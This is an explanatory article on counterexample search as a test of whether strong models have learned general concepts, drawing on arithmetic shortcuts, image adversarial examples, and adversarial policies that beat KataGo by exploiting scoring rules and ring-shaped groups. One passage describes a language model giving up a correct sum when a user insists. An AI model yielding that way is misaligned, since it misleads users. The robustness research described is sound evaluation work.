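# Searching for counterexamples to test whether strong models have learned general concepts

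## Why a near-perfect score leaves the method open

Counterexample search tests whether a machine-learning model has learned the general concept that its test scores suggest. A counterexample is a valid input that the model gets wrong even though it falls within the competence people attribute to the model. Ordinary testing draws random inputs from a fixed source and reports the share the model gets right. In a counterexample search, a person or program (the adversary) chooses inputs to make a fixed model (the victim) fail. Researchers have run such searches against language models that do arithmetic, models trained on records of chess games, and Go programs far stronger than any human player. The Go programs lost to an opponent who exploited large rings of connected stones.

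Researchers search for counterexamples because a test score records behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in general. Two procedures can differ at every step and still agree on nearly every input in a test. An addition problem small enough to work out by hand shows how.

### An adder that checks five columns

Suppose a network adds two 10-digit numbers, with each digit drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 9. The method taught in school works from right to left. In each column, it adds the two digits and any carry from the column to the right, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries a one to the left if the total is ten or more.

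This is hard to shorten because of columns whose digits sum to exactly nine. Such a column passes on an incoming carry, which raises its sum to ten, but produces no carry otherwise. A column that sums to ten or more always produces a carry, and one that sums to eight or less never does. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more and 10 sum to nine, so a column produces a carry by itself with probability 0.45 and is the kind that only passes one on with probability 0.1.

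The imagined network uses a shortcut to decide whether a column receives a carry. It checks only the five columns to the right, and adds one if the nearest column that doesn't sum to nine sums to ten or more. If all five sum to nine, it defaults to no carry.

That assumption fails when a carry started further down. So the network gets a sum wrong exactly when some column produces a carry and the next five columns to its left all sum to nine. With ten columns in total, the column that produces the carry has to be one of the five on the right, or there is no room for the five nines. Two such patterns would need twelve columns, so at most one can occur in a sum and the five probabilities simply add up:

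$$5 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^5 = 2.25 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is about one sum in 44,000. The chance that the network gets through a test of 10,000 random sums without a single error is

$$(1 - 2.25 \times 10^{-5})^{10\,000} \approx e^{-0.225} \approx 0.80.$$

Four times out of five, then, the tester sees the perfect score that a correct adder would get. In the remaining cases the tester usually sees one error and a score of 99.99%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The chance of a perfect score depends heavily on how many columns the network checks. A network that checks four columns scores perfectly about 7% of the time, and one that checks six does so about 98% of the time, even though it also fails on every carry that has to cross a longer run of nines.

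An adversary who suspects the shortcut needs one sum:

```
    1,234,999,999
  + 1,111,000,001
  ---------------
    2,346,000,000    correct answer
    2,345,000,000    the network's answer
```

The rightmost column gives 9 + 1 = 10 and produces a carry. The next five columns give 9 + 0 = 9 and pass it on. The carry should reach the seventh column, but the network defaults to no carry after five nines in a row, so it writes 5 instead of 6 and its answer is one million too small. If the adversary changes the leftmost 9 of the run to an 8, the problem becomes 1,234,899,999 + 1,111,000,001 and the network correctly gives 2,345,900,000. The numbers are nearly the same size in both problems, but the second has a run of four nines instead of five.

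Getting 10,000 random sums right puts a limit on the model's error rate for further random sums, but the adversary does not pick sums at random. The adversary's advantage comes entirely from having a guess about the model's method and choosing sums to test it.

### General procedures and collections of heuristics

A general procedure is a method that gives the right output on every input in a stated domain because it follows the rule that defines the task. School addition, for example, repeats the same step in every column, so it gives the right sum however long a run of nines is.

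A collection of heuristics is a set of many rules, each right on some inputs, that together give mostly correct outputs. The five-column network fits this description if its shortcut is written as separate rules: add one if the next column sums to ten or more; add one if the next column sums to nine and the one after it to ten or more; and so on up to five columns. Each rule is right whenever it applies, so the errors come from the inputs that none of them covers.

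A network with ten such rules would get every 10-digit sum right but some 11-digit sums wrong. Whether its method is general depends on whether the claim's stated domain is 10-digit addition or all addition.

The contrast also appears in real models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that a small share of the models' neurons, about 200 per layer, accounts for most of the arithmetic, and that 91% of these neurons respond to a simple pattern that a person can recognise. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, an operand is even. The small effects of many neurons combine to produce the answer, 158. When the researchers switched off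 the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both an algorithm and memorised answers. They acknowledge that people defined the patterns they looked for, and that these models read numbers in chunks of several digits, which makes the school method harder to learn.

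Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that real language models of around seven or eight billion parameters use a shortcut similar to the five-column one, looking only one column ahead. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it must choose the first digit before it has worked out the others. In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to nine, and a model that checks only that column cannot tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Their overall accuracy comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest. They predict that such a model gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but this figure treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Random digits sum to nine one time in ten, so a model that guesses in those cases would be right about 95% of the time, and three of the four accuracies they measured in two of the models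 are two to three points higher than that. Their test that sorts problems by carry pattern is more convincing. The two models struggled with the first digit when the tens column summed to nine, whether or not there was a carry into it, and did well otherwise.

However, wrong answers at carries can also come from occasional slips in execution. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of up to 100 digits. Many errors occurred at columns that sum to nine or ten, just below or at the threshold for carrying. For several models, these errors looked like independent slips. If a model errs independently with probability $p$ at each such column, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$, and this formula often came close to the observed pattern. Such a model has no particular sum on which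 it must fail, so an adversary can only make failure more likely by including many of these columns. The five-column network, by contrast, fails on 1,234,999,999 + 1,111,000,001 every time. Repeating a failed problem is therefore a simple first step towards telling a fixed shortcut from unreliable execution.

### Why training does not settle the matter

Rewarding correct answers during training often gives the general procedure no advantage over other methods that score equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test inputs from the same source as the training inputs. If the process selects only for that performance, the model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary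 as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On problems that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. No one could have predicted from the usual scores which copies would do better on these problems.

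Models with nearly the same very high score can get different inputs wrong. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with two different training histories reached 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy but gave different answers on 2.7% of inputs. Since their error rates add up to only 2.9%, they had hardly any errors in common.

A model can also predict well while using the wrong law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet, which should be easy for a network that already uses Newton's law. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was nonsensical and changed with the sample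 of solar systems. The network could predict orbits accurately, much as Kepler could, but it had not learned Newton's law.

Training may not always end in a patchwork. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) presents evidence that models which behave alike can share a compact mechanism, and *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) revisits what makes the carry learnable for small networks that learn multiplication from scratch. A high score is compatible with either outcome, so telling them apart requires further evidence.

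### Adversarial examples

The practice of deliberately searching for failures comes largely from work on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier switch to a wrong answer. They called such pictures adversarial examples and used optimisation to find the changes. Random changes are much less effective. One classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none of the adversarial versions right.

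*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) concludes that classifiers with excellent test results are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label. It compares such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only where visitors normally go. The counterexamples in this reference don't have to be slightly altered versions of other inputs. The addition problem above, for example, is an ordinary sum.

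### Go and the programs that play it

Several later cases come from the board game Go. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

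An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of points, that a group encloses. The opponent normally can't play on a single enclosed point unless the move captures something, because the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and can't fill either one first. If a group doesn't have two eyes, its player has to make them, connect the group to a safe one, or capture the stones around it before it runs out of liberties.

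In Go, a ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly leaves a group with one liberty. The defender extends by one stone and has two liberties, the attacker takes one away, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If they reach the edge, the group dies. If they run into a stone of the defender's colour, the group usually escapes, so one stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome. As with the carry, the result can depend on something many steps away, but a rule that uses only what is nearby will be right most of the time.

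Modern Go programs choose moves using tree search and two networks, or one network with two outputs. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, liken the networks to intuition and the search to simulation. The policy network gives each possible next move a probability, which is high for moves that look promising. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search starts from the current position and follows likely moves until it reaches a position it has not examined yet. The networks evaluate that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for all the moves that led there. The search then starts again from the current position, now favouring the moves that have done well so far. The number of positions the program examines in this way before each move is called its number of visits.

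The number of visits per move has a large effect on a Go program's strength. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, plays at about the level of a top-100 European player with its policy network alone, and that with 4,096 visits per move it plays much better than the best humans.

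KataGo learns by self-play, from games against itself. Training pushes the policy network towards the moves that the tree search preferred, and the value network towards the results of the games. Better networks improve the search, which then produces better training data. Wang and colleagues point out that this process tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover, because one copy of the program will exploit them against the other. It protects much less against a weakness that appears only in positions neither copy has a reason to aim for. More visits help only partly, because the search relies on the value network wherever it stops before the end of the game.

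When an adversary beats such a program, or finds a sum that an adder gets wrong, the model may lack the concept, have a rough version of it that breaks at some length or size, or have the right procedure and have slipped. If a strong search finds no failure, it is also unclear how much reason that gives us to believe that the model has the general procedure, rather than a shortcut that fails only beyond the lengths or sizes that were checked.

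## What counts as a fair counterexample

A wrong answer counts against a model only if the claim about the model covers that input. Researchers need to define which inputs the claim covers before the search starts, because once a failure is known, the model's supporters may be tempted to narrow the claim to exclude it, and critics may be tempted to widen the claim to include it.

For the five-column adder, the claim being tested might be that the network correctly adds any two 10-digit numbers. A calculator would provide the correct sums. The adversary could submit any such pair, in the same format as the training data, and would see only the network's answers. A short program for school addition gets all of these sums right, so none of them is unreasonably hard.

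In security research, a threat model states what the adversary is trying to achieve, what it knows about the system it attacks and what it may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an adversary with no limits could edit the network's weights. Carlini and colleagues also expect attackers to stay within the stated threat model. A failure outside it can be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

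### The claim and the oracle

Researchers should state whether occasional errors would refute their claim. One wrong sum refutes the claim that a model always adds correctly, but not the claim that it has a correct method and sometimes makes mistakes. For a model that continues chess games, the claim can be that it is sound, meaning it never follows a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one. The rules of chess then determine both which sequences are valid tests and whether the model's continuation is correct.

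The oracle has to be far more reliable than the victim, because a search looks for rare disagreements between the two. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the failure rate that a tester will record on average:

$$\text{recorded rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, $t$ is the share of real failures that the oracle catches, and $f$ is the share of correct answers that it wrongly rejects. Suppose an oracle catches every error of the five-column adder but rejects one correct answer in 1,000. On random sums $\alpha$ is 0.0000225, so the recorded failure rate is about 0.00102, and roughly 98% of the recorded failures are correct answers. Using a calculator as the oracle avoids this problem, but using a second language model as judge may not.

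In Go, the final score serves as the oracle, and even that led to a dispute. When people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs often use, generally count the stones still on the board. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited this difference. It left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo got no points for territory containing the adversary's stones, and lost.

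Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that players should capture dead stones before applying these rules, and that by any realistic judgement KataGo had won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had configured KataGo to play by a version of these rules, that no other set of rules was more common in its training, and that they had switched off the optional features that make its play more human. This shows that KataGo made a losing move under the rules it was using, but not that it misjudged which stones were alive, which is the more interesting claim. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which captures large rings of stones. Its wins don't depend on this dispute, because the captured stones are actually removed from the board.

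### What the adversary may see

Adversaries differ in how much of the victim they can inspect. Some see only its outputs, some also see the probabilities it gives to each possible output, and some have full access to its weights, which is called white-box access. Black-box access usually means that the adversary can submit inputs and see some form of output, although definitions vary. Wang and colleagues use the term grey-box for their setting, where the adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go program can do this. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also lists the model version and the number of queries as things to state.

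Access to the network matters much less when a search succeeds than when it fails. If the adversary finds a sum that the network gets wrong, anyone can check the sum, whether the adversary found it by reading the weights or by guessing. If the adversary finds nothing, how much we learn depends on how strong the search was. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with full access because a model that withstands an adversary who knows everything about it should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't follow.

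### A baseline, and the test of non-transitivity

A failure on a problem that nobody can solve is weak evidence about whether a model has a particular concept. The tester therefore needs a baseline, a person or program that ought to succeed on the same input. A baseline is easy to find for addition but harder for Go, because perfect play is far out of reach and every program makes mistakes. A stronger program could beat KataGo just by making fewer mistakes.

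Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call a program an attack if it beat KataGo by playing better Go in general, even if it needed only a fraction of KataGo's training. They look instead for non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong human players, but human amateurs beat the adversary. An adversary that loses to amateurs can't be winning by playing better Go overall, so it must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

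The evidence that a human novice can beat these adversaries is good, though not perfect. One of the researchers, a novice, won both his games against the ring-capturing adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the earlier adversary twice by more than 250 points. The researchers also let the public play the ring-capturing adversary online for a month. Over more than 2,300 games, it was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

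However, the adversary chooses its moves by predicting its opponent's replies, and in these games it was predicting KataGo's replies, not a person's. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed the results, since the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo. Ordinary Go programs give another reason to agree with them. These programs also predict that their opponent will play as they would, but they still beat novices easily because a sound move works against both good and bad replies. An adversary that has to predict a novice's replies correctly to win is not a strong player.

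### Three definitions of robustness

Beating a program once doesn't show how serious its weakness is. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes three definitions of robustness that measure different things.

A program is human-robust if it never makes a serious mistake that a reasonably skilled person would have avoided. The precise definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything and can hand some of the program's decisions to such a person. The program fails if there are moments when the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome, which in Go means winning instead of losing. The observer is needed because the person can't be expected to know when the program is about to blunder. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses. "Intentionally" rules out accidental successes, such as when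 a beginner wastes moves capturing stones that were already lost and happens to remove stones the adversary needed later. The definition is also relative to a set of opponents, since one could invent an opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of finding a winning attack. For a victim $\pi$ and a level $p$, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,\text{compute to train } \pi' : \pi' \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

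where the adversary $\pi'$ may use no more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments only give upper bounds. One bound comes for free. A copy of the victim wins half its games against the victim, so $R_{0.5}$ is never more than the cost of training the victim in the first place. An adversary with the weights can make that copy without any training at all, which brings $R_{0.5}$ down to zero. The measure is therefore meaningless without a stated level of access.

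Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's win rate against the adversary rises as the victim gets more search per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim's win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary, extra search does less to correct the mistake the adversary exploits than to improve the victim's play in general.

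Human robustness bears most directly on whether a program has a concept that people have. A program could have the other two kinds of robustness without having the concept. For example, a program that lacks the concept of a living group could still be difficult to attack because the positions that expose the gap are hard to reach. It could also recover with more search because the search plays out the capture move by move, even though the network still misjudges the position.

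### Altered positions and altered questions

Lan and colleagues looked for failures in Go differently. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that didn't change who was winning, and checked whether a program that had chosen a good move in the original position would now choose a bad one. The exact value of a Go position is unknown, so they used KataGo with 800 visits as the oracle. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. Since the oracle might overlook the same moves as the program being tested, they made it consider the move that had been best before the stones were added.

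They tested KataGo with 50 visits on 19 games that another program, AlphaGo Zero, had played against itself. In 68% of the games, they found that adding stones to a position could lead KataGo to play a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. They also showed 100 examples from all their experiments to three amateur players, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. The amateurs recognised every bad move by a network playing alone, but only 70% of those by programs that used search.

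These results look strong when judged by a human baseline, but Wang and colleagues object that the input is unrealistic. The input to KataGo's network includes the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones appear in that history as the latest moves. When a stone of each colour is added, the history implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a pointless move. They also argue that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

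Lan and colleagues' own analysis supports the first part of this objection. They found that the attacks often worked because the programs relied too heavily on the last move. In one example, KataGo's network found the right move once the history showed a different last move. When they averaged the network's outputs for the original history and a reordered one, the attack's success rate against the network alone fell from 84% to 58% of games with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. These figures don't show how many failures the history caused, because the original, misleading history still had half the weight in the average.

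Whether these positions are counterexamples depends on the claim. Lan and colleagues want a program that plays decently from any state of the game, as people can, and the positions are counterexamples to the claim that KataGo does this. They are much weaker evidence that KataGo doesn't understand which stones are in danger. In real games, the last move is usually a good clue to where the next one should go, and a program that relies too much on this clue could make the same mistakes. A fairer test would reach the same board through moves that KataGo would have played.

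Their experiment with NoGo, a game played on a Go board where capturing is forbidden, has a clearer baseline. The victim had won all 1,000 of its games against an older kind of program. Yet in 10 of 20 games, they found altered positions where the victim made a serious mistake that the older program could identify.

With language models, an adversary can also change the question by arguing. Suppose a model correctly answers 2,346,000,000 to the sum from the previous section, and the user insists that the total is 2,345,000,000. If the model gives in, its final answer is wrong even though it added correctly. It has deferred to the user, which would refute a claim that it sticks to correct answers under pressure. To test whether the model can add, the tester should submit the sum alone in a new conversation, where a model that miscomputes it will still get it wrong.

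### Success rates and error rates

In Lan and colleagues' Go experiment, the search succeeded in 68% of games, where success meant finding at least one altered position that KataGo handled incorrectly. Their recorded games had about 600,000 altered positions per game to choose from, so KataGo could still have handled nearly all of them correctly.

When a model's answers vary at random, repeated attempts can also make a rare success likely. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They distinguish between using a search as an existence proof, which needs only one valid example, and using it as a measurement, which requires defining exactly what the rate measures. *Physical AI* (2026) also warns against comparing success rates across different threat models.

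In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained programs to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet, then compared how often they fell under random testing and under a guided search. Starting from random standing poses, a typical program fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The researchers then trained a separate neural network to predict which poses were risky, using falls from earlier in training, when falls were more common. A search guided by these predictions typically found a fall within 33 attempts.

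A search can still be used to estimate the ordinary error rate if the tester corrects for how it chose the inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ comes up in ordinary use, $q(x)$ the probability that the search picks it, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the model fails on the $i$-th input and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $n$ inputs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

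Suppose an adversary tests the five-column adder only on sums where the rightmost column produces a carry and the next five columns sum to nine. The network fails every time, so the adversary's success rate is 100%. Such sums make up $0.45 \times 0.1^5$ of all random sums, so each failure gets a weight of 0.0000045, which is also the estimated error rate. The true error rate is five times higher, because the same pattern can start in any of five columns and this search tried only one. The correction works only if the search has some chance of picking each input on which the model fails.

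Whether a counterexample is fair also depends on what ordinary use looks like. Someone who adds up prices ending in 99 will meet runs of nines more often than someone who adds random digits. For a Go program, what matters is how often ordinary opponents steer the game into the positions that the adversary exploits, which the adversary's win rate doesn't measure.

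## Weaknesses that expert players found by hand

Strong players were finding positions that Go and chess programs misjudge well before anyone automated the search for such positions. An expert usually suspects that a program has not learned some concept, then looks for a position where that concept matters. The failure is often easy to confirm, but its cause is less obvious. The network may misjudge the position, the program's search may stop too early to correct the error, or the training games may never have included anything similar.

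### Lee Sedol's move 78

The most famous human success came during a match rather than a planned test. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its first three games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Lee was behind in the fourth game when he placed a stone in the middle of AlphaGo's position at move 78. AlphaGo responded badly and lost the game.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, tweeted during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. He said its value network estimated about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and that the estimate didn't collapse until around move 87. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had given Lee's move a probability of one in 10,000.

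That last figure can't fully explain the mistake, though people often cite it because the search spends little time on moves to which the policy network assigns a low probability. By move 79 the stone was on the board and AlphaGo could search from the actual position, yet its estimate stayed wrong for several more moves. This suggests that AlphaGo misjudged the fight itself and that its search was too shallow to correct the error. Lee had no theory about AlphaGo from which anyone could predict which other fights it would misjudge, and outsiders couldn't check because DeepMind never released the program.

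### Ladders

Ladders, the zigzag chases across the board, are a cleaner test because even a beginner can read one. ELF OpenGo, a public Go program that learns from self-play in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Yet according to *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, it sometimes plays out a ladder that doesn't work and loses the game as a result.

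David Wu, who created KataGo, suspected that the networks fail to connect a ladder with stones far away along the diagonal. Writing as lightvector in *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ* (2019), he reported that giving a network the number of liberties of each group did little to improve how it handled ladders, so miscounting wasn't the problem. Search can make up for this weakness in the network with enough visits, but that takes a lot of computation because it has to solve the same ladder again in every line of play it considers. A person reads the ladder once and rereads it only when a move might change the result.

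Wu responded by having a hand-written routine work out the ladders and give the results to KataGo's network as an extra input. After that he saw no more mistakes in common ladders. The input hurts KataGo's play in rare positions where a player should chase a ladder that doesn't work, because the forcing moves help to kill another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol once played such a game. In these positions, the input marks the ladder as failing, so the network steers the search away from it. Wu accepted this because ordinary ladders are at least 100 times more common.

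A network without this input can still tell whether a ladder works, at least in the simplest cases. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) tested Leela Zero's network, without search, on 50 pairs of positions. In each pair, one position had a defender's stone in the ladder's path and the other didn't. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability (geometric mean) of 39.7% when the ladder worked and 3.4% when it didn't.

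The extra input didn't deal with every ladder either. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a player called sunshower (2021) posted a position where KataGo chose a losing move that relied on a ladder that didn't work, even after more than 500,000 playouts (roughly the same as visits). An earlier KataGo network had no trouble with the position, so further training had made this case worse. Someone replied that KataGo had misread a deep tactic for breaking the ladder, and that this wasn't a blind spot.

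### Large groups and rings

A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. Issue 877 on Leela Zero's GitHub page collects positions where the program fails to recognize that a large group is in atari, or that a particular move would put it there. An intermediate player would see this at once. Search doesn't always fix such mistakes. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019), a player described a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% while missing the danger of filling one of its own liberties, and it still missed the danger at 10,000 playouts.

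Wu attributed the blind spot to how networks count liberties, which they do well for small groups but poorly for large, sprawling ones. Leela Zero's network receives as input only the current and recent positions and whose turn it is. When Wu added liberty counts to the input, as KataGo does, this kind of blind spot disappeared as far as he could tell. Another player in the thread, moha, suspected a defect in how Leela Zero's training handled some ataris and the legality of moves. Wu's result favours the counting explanation, but he gave no figures, and KataGo differs from Leela Zero in many other ways.

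He also looked at groups that form a ring. A "false" eye is an enclosed point that looks like an eye, but the stones around it aren't all directly connected, so the opponent can threaten to capture some of them and force the player to fill the point. In a ring-shaped group, these stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, and then two false eyes are enough to keep the whole group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon.

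In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalled testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on large rings a couple of years before the automated attack on KataGo. Both programs often misjudged the rings. He has since said that he saw the same errors in all four independently trained programs he tried, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. He thinks the errors arise because the network's method counts the same eyes or liberties repeatedly around the ring. KataGo's liberty counts didn't prevent this. Training rarely corrects the problem because large rings are uncommon, and many of the groups that form them are alive anyway.

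Wang and colleagues learned of this weakness only after training the adversary that exploits it. Wu had shown that the networks misjudge rings already on the board, but not that an opponent could reliably get a strong program to build one and then leave it open to capture.

### A position built to be easy for people

Wang and colleagues credit a hand-built board position by Michael Dennis, one of the team, with inspiring the project that produced that adversary. The hand-built position in their paper, presumably his, has several separate columns of black stones and a large white group on the right. Black wins by connecting all the columns, which surrounds and captures the white group. Neighbouring columns have two empty points between them, and Black needs only one to connect them, so Black can respond to a White move on one by taking the other. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any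 two columns.

A person can follow this rule without reading ahead. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers suspect that the difficulty is the long horizon, since Black has to answer every threat correctly over many moves and a single lapse loses the game. This is plausible, and the lapses could then be quite rare. If Black had to find ten such answers and had a 5% chance of missing each, it would lose $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of its games. The result shows that KataGo doesn't apply the simple rule reliably, but not whether the network misjudges the gaps or the search fails to see far enough. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the games at different numbers of visits.

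The position gave the researchers a reason to look for an opponent who could beat KataGo. It would never arise in a normal game, so it isn't evidence that such an opponent exists.

Other known failures are weaker evidence of missing concepts. Some opening sequences, such as variations of the Flying Dagger, require unusual moves that programs fail to find, but people also learn these sequences largely by memory. Wu dealt with them by adding a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. This occasionally beats a program, but a good move often happens to break the symmetry.

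### Fortresses and the Penrose position

A fortress in chess is a position where one side has more pieces but can't break through, so the game is a draw. People recognise a fortress by seeing that no plan works. A program that searches move by move finds many harmless moves and calculates a large material advantage, and there may be no line short enough to show that the advantage won't produce a win.

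In 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading chess program, by keeping the position closed and offering sacrifices until the program took excessive risks to win.

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a puzzle of this kind, hoping to learn what is unique about the human brain. White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and some pawns. But the pawns shut in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. White can capture a rook immediately, but this opens the position and loses.

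In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues assembled 53 positions from this puzzle, a similar one by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. They scored a program on whether its evaluation after searching was close to the true result, not on its choice of move, because a program can choose a correct move while evaluating the position wrongly. In one example, White has only two legal moves and both draw. AlphaZero's network evaluated both as wins, and only the search brought the estimate down to a draw.

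Some of the variations work like controlled experiments. Giving Black another bishop that was free to move made one position harder for Stockfish, a leading chess program, though not meaningfully different for a human player. Giving Black a rook that couldn't move made the position easier for Stockfish. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that mobile pieces add lines to search, while trapped pieces make it easier for Stockfish to detect a likely stalemate, which is a draw because a player has no legal move. These were informal observations with a version of Stockfish below full strength, but they suggest that search is at least part of the program's difficulty.

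Stockfish, AlphaZero and Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, were also compared using shorter and longer searches. Stockfish and Crystal searched for two minutes per move in the shorter setting and 20 minutes in the longer one. AlphaZero simulated one million lines in the shorter setting and 100 million in the longer one.

| Program | Correct, shorter search | Correct, longer search |
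|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |

Stockfish 15 gained 14 points when given ten times as much time. Crystal did almost as well in two minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20, which suggests that built-in knowledge of fortresses can replace a lot of search, although Crystal also discards fewer moves during its search. AlphaZero gained only about four points from a hundred times as much search, so too little search is not its main problem. Stockfish 15 dates from 2022, and newer engines may do better.

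The researchers then trained AlphaZero differently to find out why it failed. A version trained faster, on smaller batches of data, solved only 3.6% of the positions. When half of its self-play games started from puzzle positions, without any solutions, it solved 96.2%. It reached 100% when these starting positions also varied in how close the game was to a draw under the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. So the architecture could handle all of these positions, but ordinary self-play had not prepared it for them. This also counts against treating the puzzle as a sign of something only human brains can do.

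That version had learned to evaluate particular families of positions, but little of this carried over to a new family based on the same concept, the fortress. With 36 positions for training and 17 chosen at random for testing, it got 15 of the 17 right, but many of the test positions were close variations of training positions. When the researchers held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, the program got only 2 of 17 right, even though it had trained on his other puzzle and the remaining positions. With so few positions the success rates are rough, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

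The researchers mainly wanted to see whether a varied team of players would do better than ordinary AlphaZero. They trained ten AlphaZero players within one network and rewarded nine of them for putting their pieces on different squares from the others. With the longer search, at least one of the ten was right in 54.7% of the positions, compared with 45.3% for ordinary AlphaZero, but reaching 54.7% would require already knowing which player was right. A practical rule for choosing a player reached 49.7%, no better than the one player trained only to win. All ten players failed on 24 of the 53 positions, so different styles of play weren't enough to supply the missing idea.

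### What a concept gives the searcher

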